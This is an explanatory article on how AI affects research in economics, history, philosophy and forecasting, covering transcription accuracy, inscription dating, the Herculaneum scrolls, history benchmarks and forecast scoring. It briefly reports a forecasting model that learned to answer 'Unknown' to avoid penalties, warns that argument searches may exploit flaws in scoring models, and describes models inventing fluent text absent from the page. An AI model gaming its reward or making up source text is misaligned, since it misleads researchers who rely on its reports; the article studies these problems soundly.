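*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method in which one AI system proposes results and another, OpenAI's Codex, looks for errors in them. Codex raised false alarms that a person had to sort through. The author considers missed errors more dangerous, because a result that passes several checks is still unproved. The numerical checks used only one set of random draws, so they could also have missed a problem.

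Economists could avoid some of these problems by writing their proofs in Lean, but they would still need data to find out whether real firms behave as the proofs assume.

### A randomised trial among social scientists

The studies so far test what agents can do, mostly without people. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026) tests what happens when social scientists get a coding agent. The company recruited researchers who did not yet use coding agents, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group for six months.

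The first wave of the same study was a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), published in May, found that 20% used coding agents at least weekly. The share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. The paper compared these users' output over the previous six months with that of others in the same field and career stage. The survey's results differed from the trial's.

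| Output over six months | Survey: agent users against non-users | Trial: researchers given an agent against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | About 10% more | 14% more |
| Working papers posted | About 75% more | No more |
| Papers submitted to journals | No more | No more |

In the survey, agent use was associated with nearly twice as many working papers, which are drafts posted online before a journal has accepted them. Early adopters may have been more productive already, as in the software studies, and Anthropic cautioned in May that its comparison was not causal. The gain in working papers did not appear when the agent was assigned at random. However, early adopters may gain more from agents because they are more skilled with them, and a trial of newcomers would miss this.

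Two features of the trial would hide a real gain. Economists often take years to get from an idea to a submission, so few projects started in March could have reached a journal by autumn. Many people in the control group also used AI, so the two groups differed only somewhat in how much they used it. In the group with free access, 34% used AI for cleaning data, against 25% of the control group. For analysis the shares were 42% and 35%, and for robustness checks 39% and 28%. Among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October.

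Still, agents could have helped people finish projects already under way, but any such help was too small to show up in submissions. Similarly, in software, AI increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. An agent can clean the data for a new project in an afternoon, but the researcher still has to decide whether the comparison is convincing, respond to colleagues' objections and write an argument that referees will accept.

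Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its own staff ran both studies. An offer of free access attracted the respondents, who reported their own output. Anthropic reported that its product had no effect on finished papers, and this result is easier to believe because it goes against the company's commercial interest. The 14% rise in new projects needs more caution, because people who have just received a free tool may be quicker to start a project or to count a half-formed idea as one.

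Many respondents to the first survey already distinguished between more papers and better social science. On a scale from 1 to 10, 88% gave a score above 5 when asked whether AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers, but 70% gave a lower score when asked whether it would improve the social sciences.

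## History: reading old texts and interpreting them

Much of a historian's time goes into finding documents, deciphering handwriting, translating, and comparing texts. Language models do these things well, and a historian can check most of the results against the original documents. If reading makes up most of the work, AI could speed up history a great deal even if it never writes a convincing historical explanation. Wei's law alone would suggest that AI should help historians less than almost anyone, because they rarely have code to rerun, as economists do.

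How far this argument applies to a task in history depends on how historians check the work. Anyone who can read the handwriting can compare a transcription with the page. Historians can check an estimated date against texts whose dates they already know. They test an explanation of why something happened by debating it, and they may never agree.

### Measuring a transcription's errors

Researchers usually measure transcriptions by the character error rate (CER). *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) gives the formula

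CER = (S + D + I) / N

where N is the number of characters in the correct text, and S, D and I are the characters that the transcription replaced, dropped and added. Suppose an account book reads "paid Hugh Moor in 1765" and a model produces "paid Hugh Moore in 1766". The model added one letter and replaced one digit. The correct text has 22 characters with spaces, so the CER is 2/22, or about 9%. The word error rate counts a word as wrong if any character in it is wrong, so here it is two words in five, or 40%.

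The formula gives both mistakes the same weight, although the extra "e" does little harm and the wrong digit moves the payment to another year. A letter of 1,500 characters read at a CER of 2% has 30 wrong characters. A historian can use the text as it stands if they are all commas and capitals, but if one is in a date or a surname, the historian may draw a false conclusion without any warning.

### Handwriting

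*Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) reports character error rates of 5.7% to 7% for language models transcribing English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. At 6%, a letter of 1,500 characters would have 90 wrong characters.

A year later Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, reported much better results in his newsletter, Generative History. For *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, he and Leddy ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro ten times on 50 letters, journals and legal documents, about 10,000 words in all. The CER was 1.67% counting every difference, and 0.69% excluding errors of punctuation and capitalization and cases where the page itself was ambiguous or illegible. Transkribus, the best-known specialised program, gets about 8% on English documents, or about 3% after its user has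 transcribed dozens of sample pages to train it. Humphries also cites a 1980s study in which experienced typists averaged 0.95% and novices 3.2% when copying typed pages, which are easier to read. Gemini cost about one cent per page.

Most of Gemini's remaining errors came from its tendency to write whatever is most probable. In 61% of the errors, it had tidied the original's spelling, punctuation or capitals. Only 6% of the errors were in names and numbers, but these matter most, and context seldom helps the model choose between dates such as 1765 and 1766.

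Humphries later found a quick way to catch most of these errors, described in Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*. Gemini's transcription had 139 wrong words out of 10,060, not counting punctuation and capitals. He had two other models read the same pages and flagged every place where either one's reading differed from Gemini's. A person then checked the 374 flagged places, about 4% of the text, against the images and found 106 of the errors. At five seconds each, that takes about half an hour for all 50 documents. The CER fell to 0.23%.

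The check missed the other 33 errors because all three models had made the same mistake, such as reading "Mooss" as "Moose". Three of these were misread dates or numbers. Catalini and colleagues' warning that models may share blind spots applied to about a quarter of the errors, which is a good result for a check that leaves 96% of the text unread.

### Where the models still misread

alix-tz, a blogger, objected that posts like Humphries's feed the hype around generative AI and wear down people's ability to think critically about it. The evidence for "solved" is indeed narrow, since it comes from 50 documents in one language that the testers picked themselves. Humphries acknowledges this, and expects other languages to catch up within a few years. A reader of the newsletter also pointed out that Google had since shut down the version of Gemini 3 Pro that he had tested, so anyone relying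 on its error rate has to measure it again for a newer model.

Older and less common scripts are much harder to transcribe. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) found that no off-the-shelf model could produce a useful transcription of medieval English court rolls. A network trained on such rolls, with help from a simple language model, got 18% of words wrong. Correction by Gemini 3 Pro lowered this to 12%, though it made the transcription of one roll worse. *CHURRO* (2025) compared systems on handwriting in 21 languages or language groups, scoring a perfect match as 100. One combination that included an earlier Gemini model scored 68 on Italian, 54 on English and 6 on Japanese.

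The most dangerous mistake a model can make is to produce fluent text that is not on the page. *CHURRO* reports that one model, unable to read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter, wrote the Dutch for "This is a letter", an error anyone would notice. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* tested models on Chinese newspapers from the 1940s, whose text runs vertically and wraps around other articles. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could no longer follow the text, they made up stories that suited the period. Humphries found no invented text in his English documents, so the risk depends heavily on the source.

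Some projects have therefore kept their older transcripts. *Lighthouse* (2026), a digital assistant for exploring civil rights archives, pilot-tested newer models on handwriting but continued to use transcripts from 2018, although these had substantial errors. It discarded those with too little readable text.

### Dating and placing Roman inscriptions

Historians who study inscriptions often work with stones that are broken, worn or far from where they first stood. They interpret a fragment by finding parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording or origins. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a system that finds parallels for Latin inscriptions. The system is a successor to Ithaca, which was built for Greek inscriptions and is described in Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues' *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using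 deep neural networks* (2022).

Aeneas takes the surviving text of an inscription and, if there is one, a photograph. A neural network trained on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for inscriptions with similar wording, dates and origins. Aeneas returns the inscriptions with the closest embeddings as parallels. Other parts of the network suggest letters for the gaps, estimate a range of dates and choose one of 62 Roman provinces. The choice of province also uses the photograph.

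For gaps of up to ten characters, Aeneas's top 20 suggestions included the right restoration 73% of the time, so the historian still has to choose among them. When the length of the gap was unknown, the figure was 58%. Aeneas picked the right province 72% of the time, and its dates fell on average within 13 years of the ranges historians had given.

Restoring missing letters is easier to check than dating an inscription, because developers can hide letters that survive and test whether the system recovers them. Only some inscriptions contain a date, for instance by naming the consuls of the year. For many others, the date in the database is a historian's judgment, based on such things as wording and lettering style. A system trained on those dates can learn historians' mistakes along with their knowledge.

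DeepMind's best-known example is the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, in which the emperor Augustus lists his achievements. The model Aeneas gave a small peak of probability for its date at 10–1 BCE and a larger one at 10–20 CE, matching the two dates that historians have argued for. In the Science News article *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, the computer scientist Yannis Assael, one of the model's developers, called this "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty". However, Aeneas relied on clues that historians can also see, such as official titles and the monuments named in the text, so its probabilities give them little new evidence for settling their disagreement.

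DeepMind also tested Aeneas with 23 people who work with inscriptions, from master's students to professors. They restored, dated and placed inscriptions from a set of 60, first alone and then with either Aeneas's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. *AI for the ancient world* (Evans, 2025) reports that they found the parallels useful starting points in 90% of cases, and that their confidence in key tasks rose by 44%. Historians using Aeneas also restored and placed inscriptions more accurately than historians or Aeneas alone.

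Evans, a historian at Macquarie University in Sydney, expects Aeneas to greatly speed up preliminary work and help specialists look beyond their own region or period. He considers its most striking ability, filling gaps in inscriptions, the least useful for research. A machine's restoration, like a scholar's, is a guess and can mislead a careless reader just as easily. He would leave interpretation to people, who would also still have to check the parallels Aeneas finds against reference works and, ideally, the stones themselves.

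### Scrolls that nobody can open

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 charred a library of papyrus scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum. Unrolling the scrolls destroys them, so the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, awards prizes for reading them without opening them.

1. A synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays, scans the scroll in three dimensions. The newest scans show details about 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre across.
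2. Software traces the rolled-up sheet through the scan and flattens it into an image. People correct the places where it has jumped to a neighbouring layer.
3. A neural network marks where it detects ink. This is hard because the ink is mostly carbon and so is the charred papyrus.
4. Papyrologists, scholars who read ancient papyri, transcribe the letters.

*Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, June 2026) reported the first complete reading of a sealed scroll. The scroll, PHerc. 1667, is the core of a larger scroll that was damaged by earlier attempts to unroll it, and it preserves the lower parts of about 22 columns. It contains a treatise on ethics, probably by a Stoic philosopher. In one passage, quoted in Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026), the writer warns that we will fail to grasp what we inquire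 into if we depart from our own nature.

A network trained on Greek text might fill in plausible words that nobody had written. Angelotti and colleagues therefore trained theirs to recognise ink only in microscopic patches, with no letters or words to learn from. The first training examples came from fragments opened long ago, where infrared photographs show the ink. Later examples came partly from the network's own predictions on sealed scrolls. Because these predictions could reinforce its mistakes, people selected them conservatively. Nine papyrologists then transcribed the text and checked one another's readings. They marked each doubtful letter and left 33 of about 860 square centimetres undeciphered.

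The contest's 2023 grand prize went to a reading of several columns from another scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4. A newer, sharper scan provided a more independent check of that reading, because the ink is directly visible in the X-ray data. That ink matches the 2023 text.

The requirement that papyrologists agree on a reading can delay the decipherment of even a few letters. Henderson and Nicolardi (2026), in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, describe a month when several teams had found the same eight Greek letters but the papyrologists could not agree on what followed. The next traces looked like either a mu or a nu. One team's clearer image revealed a single diagonal stroke, which showed that the traces were an alpha and an iota. The phrase probably means "that which is in itself desirable", an expression also found in Aristotle.

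These readings add facts to a period with few sources. The title inside a third scroll, PHerc. 139, showed that the philosopher Philodemus's *On Gods* had at least eight books, of which scholars had securely identified only the first. Most of the library remains unread. According to Marianas Variety's *Complete text of carbonized Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time*, researchers have scanned about 45 scrolls and fragments, and more than 600 scrolls are still unopened. Angelotti and colleagues estimate that 179 of them are complete or nearly so and hold 21,000 to 36,000 columns, about a thousand times as many as PHerc. 1667. Scientific American reports that AI coding agents help the team try new methods faster. But the software still fails where the layers are tightly pressed together, and every reading needs papyrologists.

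### Tests of historical knowledge

Once a text has been read correctly, historians still have to interpret it. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024), an early test of models' knowledge of history, drew four-choice questions from a databank on 600 past societies. The seven models tested scored between 33.6% and 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

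Newer models get close to perfect scores on school history examinations. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving examination in history from three recent years. The two best scored above 96%, while pupils averaged 44.1%. The questions and answers were online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

The essay scores are weak evidence of historical judgment. Some topics required an argument against the stated thesis, but models often agreed with it. GPT-5.4 did so in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong way averaged 14.68 points out of 15, against 14.69 for the others. On one question, six of the eight models ordered sources by comparing their contents and ignored when each was written. This is a basic mistake in history, because a chronicle written in 1500 about events in 1200 is primarily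 evidence about 1500.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses harder questions. Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for 1,300 years, with 10,891 criteria for scoring the answers. The best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100 on the main tasks. The models did worst at integrating conflicting viewpoints, where they met between 1% and 23% of the criteria. Another model scored the answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with historians' scores.

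On historical reasoning, the best models were competitive with about 20 history professors and doctoral students, so the low totals do not show that models reason worse than historians. The models were far behind on defining terms and stating facts when the historians could consult books. Letting the models search for documents did not help much, because few of the relevant sources are available digitally. Better transcription could remove part of that weakness. Most of the models tested date from 2025, so current ones probably also score higher.

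The historians also discarded questions that were too contested for them to write stable criteria. This was sensible for a test, but it removed the disputes on which historians spend much of their effort, so even a score of 100 would not show whether a model can make progress on them.

### Whether more sources settle more arguments

Historians are most positive about AI's ability to read old texts. The project to edit the letters of the US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore had relied on historians and students to transcribe them. One of its editors writes in American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* that Gemini 3 Pro "changed things". Humphries expects mass transcription to make some previously impossible projects feasible, but he would still leave critical editions, in which every word matters, to people. The historians who wrote Gao and colleagues' questions were less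 impressed. They tried using models to help write the reference answers, but found that the models misunderstood old terms and how events had unfolded, so they wrote every sentence themselves.

These people describe their own projects, and none of them measured whether historians finish more work or settle more questions. AI should help historians most with questions they can answer by counting. FromThePage, a company that runs a transcription platform, notes that volunteers avoid account books but will correct a machine's draft of them. It expects this to lead to more large economic histories, such as studies of mortgages secured on enslaved people. A historian who can search every ledger in an archive can establish how common such loans were and when they spread.

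Counting can also rule out an explanation. If a trading company's debts were already growing before a war, the war cannot have started its troubles. But several explanations usually remain, and choosing among them means judging what would have happened otherwise, which neither ledgers nor an economist's data record. Governments published thousands of documents on the origins of the First World War in the 1920s and 1930s, and historians still disagree about how much Germany was to blame.

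More sources also take longer to read. Suppose finding and transcribing documents takes half the time needed to write a book, reading them takes a quarter, and working out and defending the argument takes the last quarter. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the book takes 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.55 of its old time, so it is finished about 1.8 times as fast. If the historian then uses three times as many documents, the total is 0.15 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.15, so the book takes longer than before but rests on much more evidence.

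A historian could have a model read and summarise extra documents. This works for finding every mention of a name, since the historian can check each one. It is riskier for working out what a writer meant or wanted others to believe, because a model that accepts a source's claims uncritically will write a clear but misleading summary, and the historian can only discover the problem by reading the source.

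## Ethics and philosophy: questions without an agreed test

Historians who disagree about a letter can reread it, but philosophers often have nothing similar to check. Two people who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong may accept all the same facts about animals and farms, and no document or experiment would settle their remaining disagreement. This is common in ethics, the part of philosophy that asks what is good and how people should act. Language models can write passable papers on such questions, but it is hard to tell whether any of those papers is an advance.

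### What would count as progress

In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) objects to colleagues who think the point of research is to accumulate truths. He notes that credible disagreement about free will, or about the basis of right and wrong, has lasted for millennia, and he expects it to continue. He thinks philosophy is more like literature, where it matters who is speaking. If he is right, AI cannot help philosophers reach final answers sooner, because philosophy does not aim at them.

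In reply to his post, one reader called the endless disagreement a selection effect, because questions leave philosophy once people find a way to answer them. Whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question and is now part of physics. The same reader counted the rejection of slavery as a lasting gain in ethics, though another doubted that philosophers deserve the credit or that the consensus is safe. A.B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers may never learn which theory of the mind is true, but they do learn which arguments for each theory fail, and why. AI could most plausibly speed up this kind of progress, since much of the work consists of trying objections against a claim until one succeeds.

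### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, makes the best-known case for pessimism. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) calls philosophy in a sense the opposite of mathematics, because a proof can end a mathematical debate but a new counterargument can always reopen a philosophical one.

Dai compares philosophy to a computer program that may revise its answer at any time. Suppose a program tests a conjecture about whole numbers by checking them one by one. It prints "true" at the start and changes this to "false" if it finds a counterexample. The program always ends up with the right answer, but somebody who sees "true" can't know whether it is final. A mathematical proof could settle the question. Dai argues that philosophers have no equivalent of proof, so they can never be sure when they have reached the right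 answer.

They also lack a good account of how philosophical reasoning works, which Dai calls metaphilosophy. He divides this reasoning into three parts, which might look like this for someone wondering whether a promise to a dead friend still binds them.

1. The person thinks of a new case or argument, such as a promise that nobody else knows about.
2. They judge whether it is convincing.
3. The experience changes how they think. They may become more suspicious of any theory that considers only an action's consequences.

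A developer could train a model to imitate the second step from philosophers' verdicts, then search for the arguments the model scores highest. Dai doubts that this is enough. The first step has few examples to learn from, and the third happens in people's heads and leaves no record. The search may also turn up arguments that exploit flaws in the scoring model.

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai explains why he thinks this matters. He believes a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and he lists five ways that might happen:

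- People solve the problems first and build the answers into AI.
- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning and build that in.
- AI learns to reason from people.
- Everyone agrees to halt technology for a long period of reflection.
- AI systems stay under the control of users who care about these questions and protect those users until they find answers.

Dai considers each of these hard to achieve while companies and countries compete.

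One commenter replied that the question is whether AI would make the gap between technological and philosophical progress wider than it would otherwise be. The commenter argued that people are only just capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them there than in technology. Dai answered that companies would probably spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it, and that nobody had proposed a safe way to speed up philosophy with machine learning. Neither had data on the size of the gap.

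A different objection starts from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science like any other and advances through small contributions from thousands of people. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) concludes from this that AI able to automate the other sciences could also automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at once, but still considers Dai more likely to be right. A commenter asked why, if philosophy is an ordinary science, people have formal models of mathematical and scientific reasoning but nothing close to one for philosophy.

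### Research that people check by thinking about it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) examines whether AI can take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He classifies research, including philosophy, by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate a result | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a precise measure improved | Much of the work on making AI more capable |
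| Normal science | Test it by experiment, or check the mathematics | Biology, physics, mathematics |
| Conceptual research | Think about it | Philosophy, futurism, some political debate |

Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual research. He is more hopeful than Dai because he expects AI to do much of the checkable work first. Some of that work could test ways to evaluate the rest, such as having one AI help a person find flaws in another AI's argument.

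Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that human judgment is systematically wrong on some tasks. Systematic error is worse than unreliability because adding judges doesn't correct it. If nine independent judges each have a 60% chance of preferring the better of two arguments, a majority will choose it about 73% of the time. But if fluent writing disguises the weaker argument, so that each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and less often with more judges.

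### GPT-4o against a newspaper's ethicist

This difficulty affects the most widely reported evidence that AI is good at ethics. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgments as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations by other people.

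The second study compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people recruited online rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

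These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to the raters. A dilemma has no answer key, so a high score for "morally correct" means the raters agreed with the advice or found it persuasive. In a slave-owning society, a panel of free citizens might well have given a high score to advice to return an escaped slave. A larger panel of equally sincere raters would have given the same result.

Style may also have affected the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about a similar study, in which people compared ten pairs of answers to moral questions, one written by ChatGPT and the other by a university student. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that tests like Dillion and colleagues' should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

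The study is better evidence of demand for AI's advice than of whether that advice is right. If people find it at least as trustworthy as a well-known philosopher's, many will probably take it.

### The parts of ethics that people can check

A moral argument usually contains some steps that people can check. For example, someone might argue that if fish feel pain, hooking them for fun is wrong, that fish do feel pain, and that hooking them for fun is therefore wrong. A proof assistant can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. Biologists can study how fish respond to injury, although whether a fish feels anything is partly a philosophical question. Only the first premise is a purely moral claim.

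Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, an AI system that separates arguments in this way. Clay (2026) writes in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* that it records each argument's premises and how they are meant to support the conclusion, so that later users can challenge either. The prototype checks formalized arguments in Lean and currently covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

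Logic can also show that several attractive moral claims conflict. Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has a series of such impossibility theorems. In the example below, a welfare of 0 means a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| World | People | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | The same 10, plus 990 others | 101 for the 10, 1 for the others | 2,000 |
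| C | The same 1,000 as in B | 3 | 3,000 |

Many people find all four of these claims plausible:

1. A world becomes better if everyone in it gains and the only other change is to add people whose lives are worth living.
2. If two worlds contain the same people, the one with more total welfare, shared equally, is better.
3. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
4. A world of 1,000 people whose lives are barely worth living is not better than a world of ten people with excellent lives.

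The first claim implies that B is better than A, and the second that C is better than B. Together with the third claim, these imply that C is better than A, which contradicts the fourth. At least one of the four must be false. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it "repugnant" to conclude that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how to avoid this conclusion. Some accept it. Others deny that adding people improves a world, or that C must be better than A whenever C is better than B and B is better than A.

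AI should be good at finding proofs like this one, and a new theorem would be a settled result. But this proof leaves most of the dispute open. There are 16 ways to accept or reject four claims, and the proof rules out only accepting all four, without showing which claim to give up.

Better evidence could settle other disputes. Someone who supports a harsh punishment only because they believe it deters crime should change their mind if it doesn't. In such cases, ethics would progress as fast as the social science it relies on. Economists find deterrence hard to measure for the same reasons that other policies are hard to study.

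### Recognising an argument that one could not have written

Philosophers can often recognise a good argument that they would not have thought of. Many once held that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that shows three o'clock. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most people would say that she doesn't know the time. This example takes about a minute to follow, but the theory lost wide support only after Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples of the same kind in 1963.

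If such cases are typical, philosophy has some of the asymmetry that Wei described, in which checking is much easier than solving. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog proposes a plan that relies on this asymmetry. Philosophers would grade a model's reasoning, regardless of its conclusions, until the model reasoned somewhat better than they do. That model would then grade the next one, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

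However, counterexamples are unusually easy to assess compared with complete moral theories. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree. In that case, the graders would keep improving without ever reaching an answer. Any weakness the first graders share could also pass to every later model.

The same post describes researcher Carl Shulman's plan to avoid relying on graders. Developers would train several AI systems with different habits of reasoning, such as how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the unverifiable questions to the ones that did best. The plan assumes that the habits that work in checkable fields also work in ethics. A system could predict elections and chemical reactions very well and still start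 from the wrong moral intuitions.

### What philosophers made of AI's papers

Philosophers already use AI to collect objections and search the literature. Two of them released PhilLit, a tool for writing literature reviews, in early 2026. Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) notes that general-purpose models may cite imaginary sources. These are fairly easy to catch because anyone can look up a reference.

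Whole papers are harder to judge. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, wrote an article through a dialogue with AI and documented the procedure so that readers could follow it. In July 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal, knowingly published an article that Anthropic's Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares himself to a "heavy-handed supervisor" of a doctoral student. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, counted more than 340 comments on Goldstein's account, from philosophers who were either furious or delighted.

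The journal's acceptance is some evidence that Claude can write publishable philosophy under close direction. It is much weaker evidence on whether Claude can find a thesis worth defending, and finding one was also the weak point of AI-written economics papers. The editors knew how Goldstein had written the article, so this was not a blind test. The journal soon decided to ban AI-authored work, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

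In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason for such bans. Readers can't examine every argument, so they look for signs that one deserves their time. One sign is that a respected colleague chose each word with care, and it is weaker if the colleague only approved a model's draft. Human effort used to give readers a quick first filter, and AI makes it unreliable. Strohmaier (2026) reports in *AI for Philosophy* that journals already receive many AI-written papers "of dubious quality", although he expects AI to drive a significant part of philosophical research and welcomes it. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one philosopher argues that a good paper, like a proof, is valuable for the understanding it gives readers, whoever wrote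 it.

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years, asking them to assess anonymized answers to philosophical questions and interviewing them about AI. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they also narrowed what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their standard because AI had met the old one, or they may have learned from better examples that formal skill was never the important part. A study of 16 people cannot show which happened, and neither can any study in which the judges may change their standards along the way.

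### Tests that could move the argument

A better test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1963 and see whether it comes up with Gettier's objection. Success on this and many similar cases would show that AI can find arguments that philosophers later accept, and would be strong evidence against Dai's claim that the first step of philosophical reasoning is too hard to learn. Repeated failure by models that do well in science would support the claim.

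Another test would check whether experts can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Researchers could take claims that philosophers widely regard as refuted, have an AI argue for or against them, and randomly assign which side each expert reads. If the experts moved towards whichever side they read, their approval of AI's arguments on open questions would be weak evidence that those arguments were good. If they reliably caught the bad arguments, the case for having philosophers grade AI would be much stronger.

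Agreement between models would be weaker evidence, since they may share blind spots. Dai warned that these could include a whole class of problems that nobody had thought to test. Agreement among philosophers has a similar weakness. Galen Strawson, replying to Kaufman, wrote that philosophy is "very vulnerable to the effects of fashion", so a growing consensus in favour of an AI's theory could mean only that the theory had become popular. It would be more convincing if critics who had tried for years to refute the theory gave up and could explain which of their own premises had been wrong.

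## Forecasting: training on questions that later get an answer

Several research groups train language models on questions about future events, such as whether a government will lose its majority by June. Once events have settled a question, a program can score the model's forecast without relying on anyone's opinion. This gives questions about society a verifiable reward, like the one that tests provide for code. Forecasting systems have improved quickly, and on short-range questions they now roughly match the best human forecasters. It is less clear how much these forecasts help anyone choose a policy.

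### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain may have been right even if the day stays dry. Forecasters therefore need a score that rewards honest probabilities over many questions. The most common one is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts:

score = (p − y)²

where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an event's true chance is 0.7.

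| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If q is the true chance, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Some reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper, such as the distance between p and y. When the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1.0 gives only 0.30, so a model trained on this penalty would learn to report probabilities that are too extreme.

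The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is also strictly proper. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training on this score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecast of zero for something that then happens would receive an infinite penalty, so the developers kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

### From news articles to training questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated 52,183 training questions from about 248,000 news articles. Their method has five steps.

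1. A language model reads an article and writes up to three questions that the article answers. A report that Ukraine's parliament has confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister becomes a question about whom parliament will confirm by that date.
2. A second model drops questions that the article does not clearly answer and keeps the best one from each article. More than 40% of these contained their own answer, so the model rewrote them, and a program deleted any that still did.
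3. Software searches a fixed archive of news for up to five relevant passages, all published at least a month before the question resolved.
4. The model being trained makes eight attempts, each consisting of an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Another model checks whether the answer matches the real one, and the usual reinforcement learning loop makes high-scoring attempts more likely.
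5. The researchers test the trained model on events after its training period. They trained on events up to April 2025 and tested on 302 questions from May to August, drawn from different news outlets.

When the reward in step 4 was only a version of the Brier score, a correct answer given with probability q earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one lost q². A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with q = 0.1, then earned 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown". The model learned to answer "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer, which raised the average reward for that guess to 0.11. The extra point does not depend on q, so an honest probability still earns the highest average reward. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

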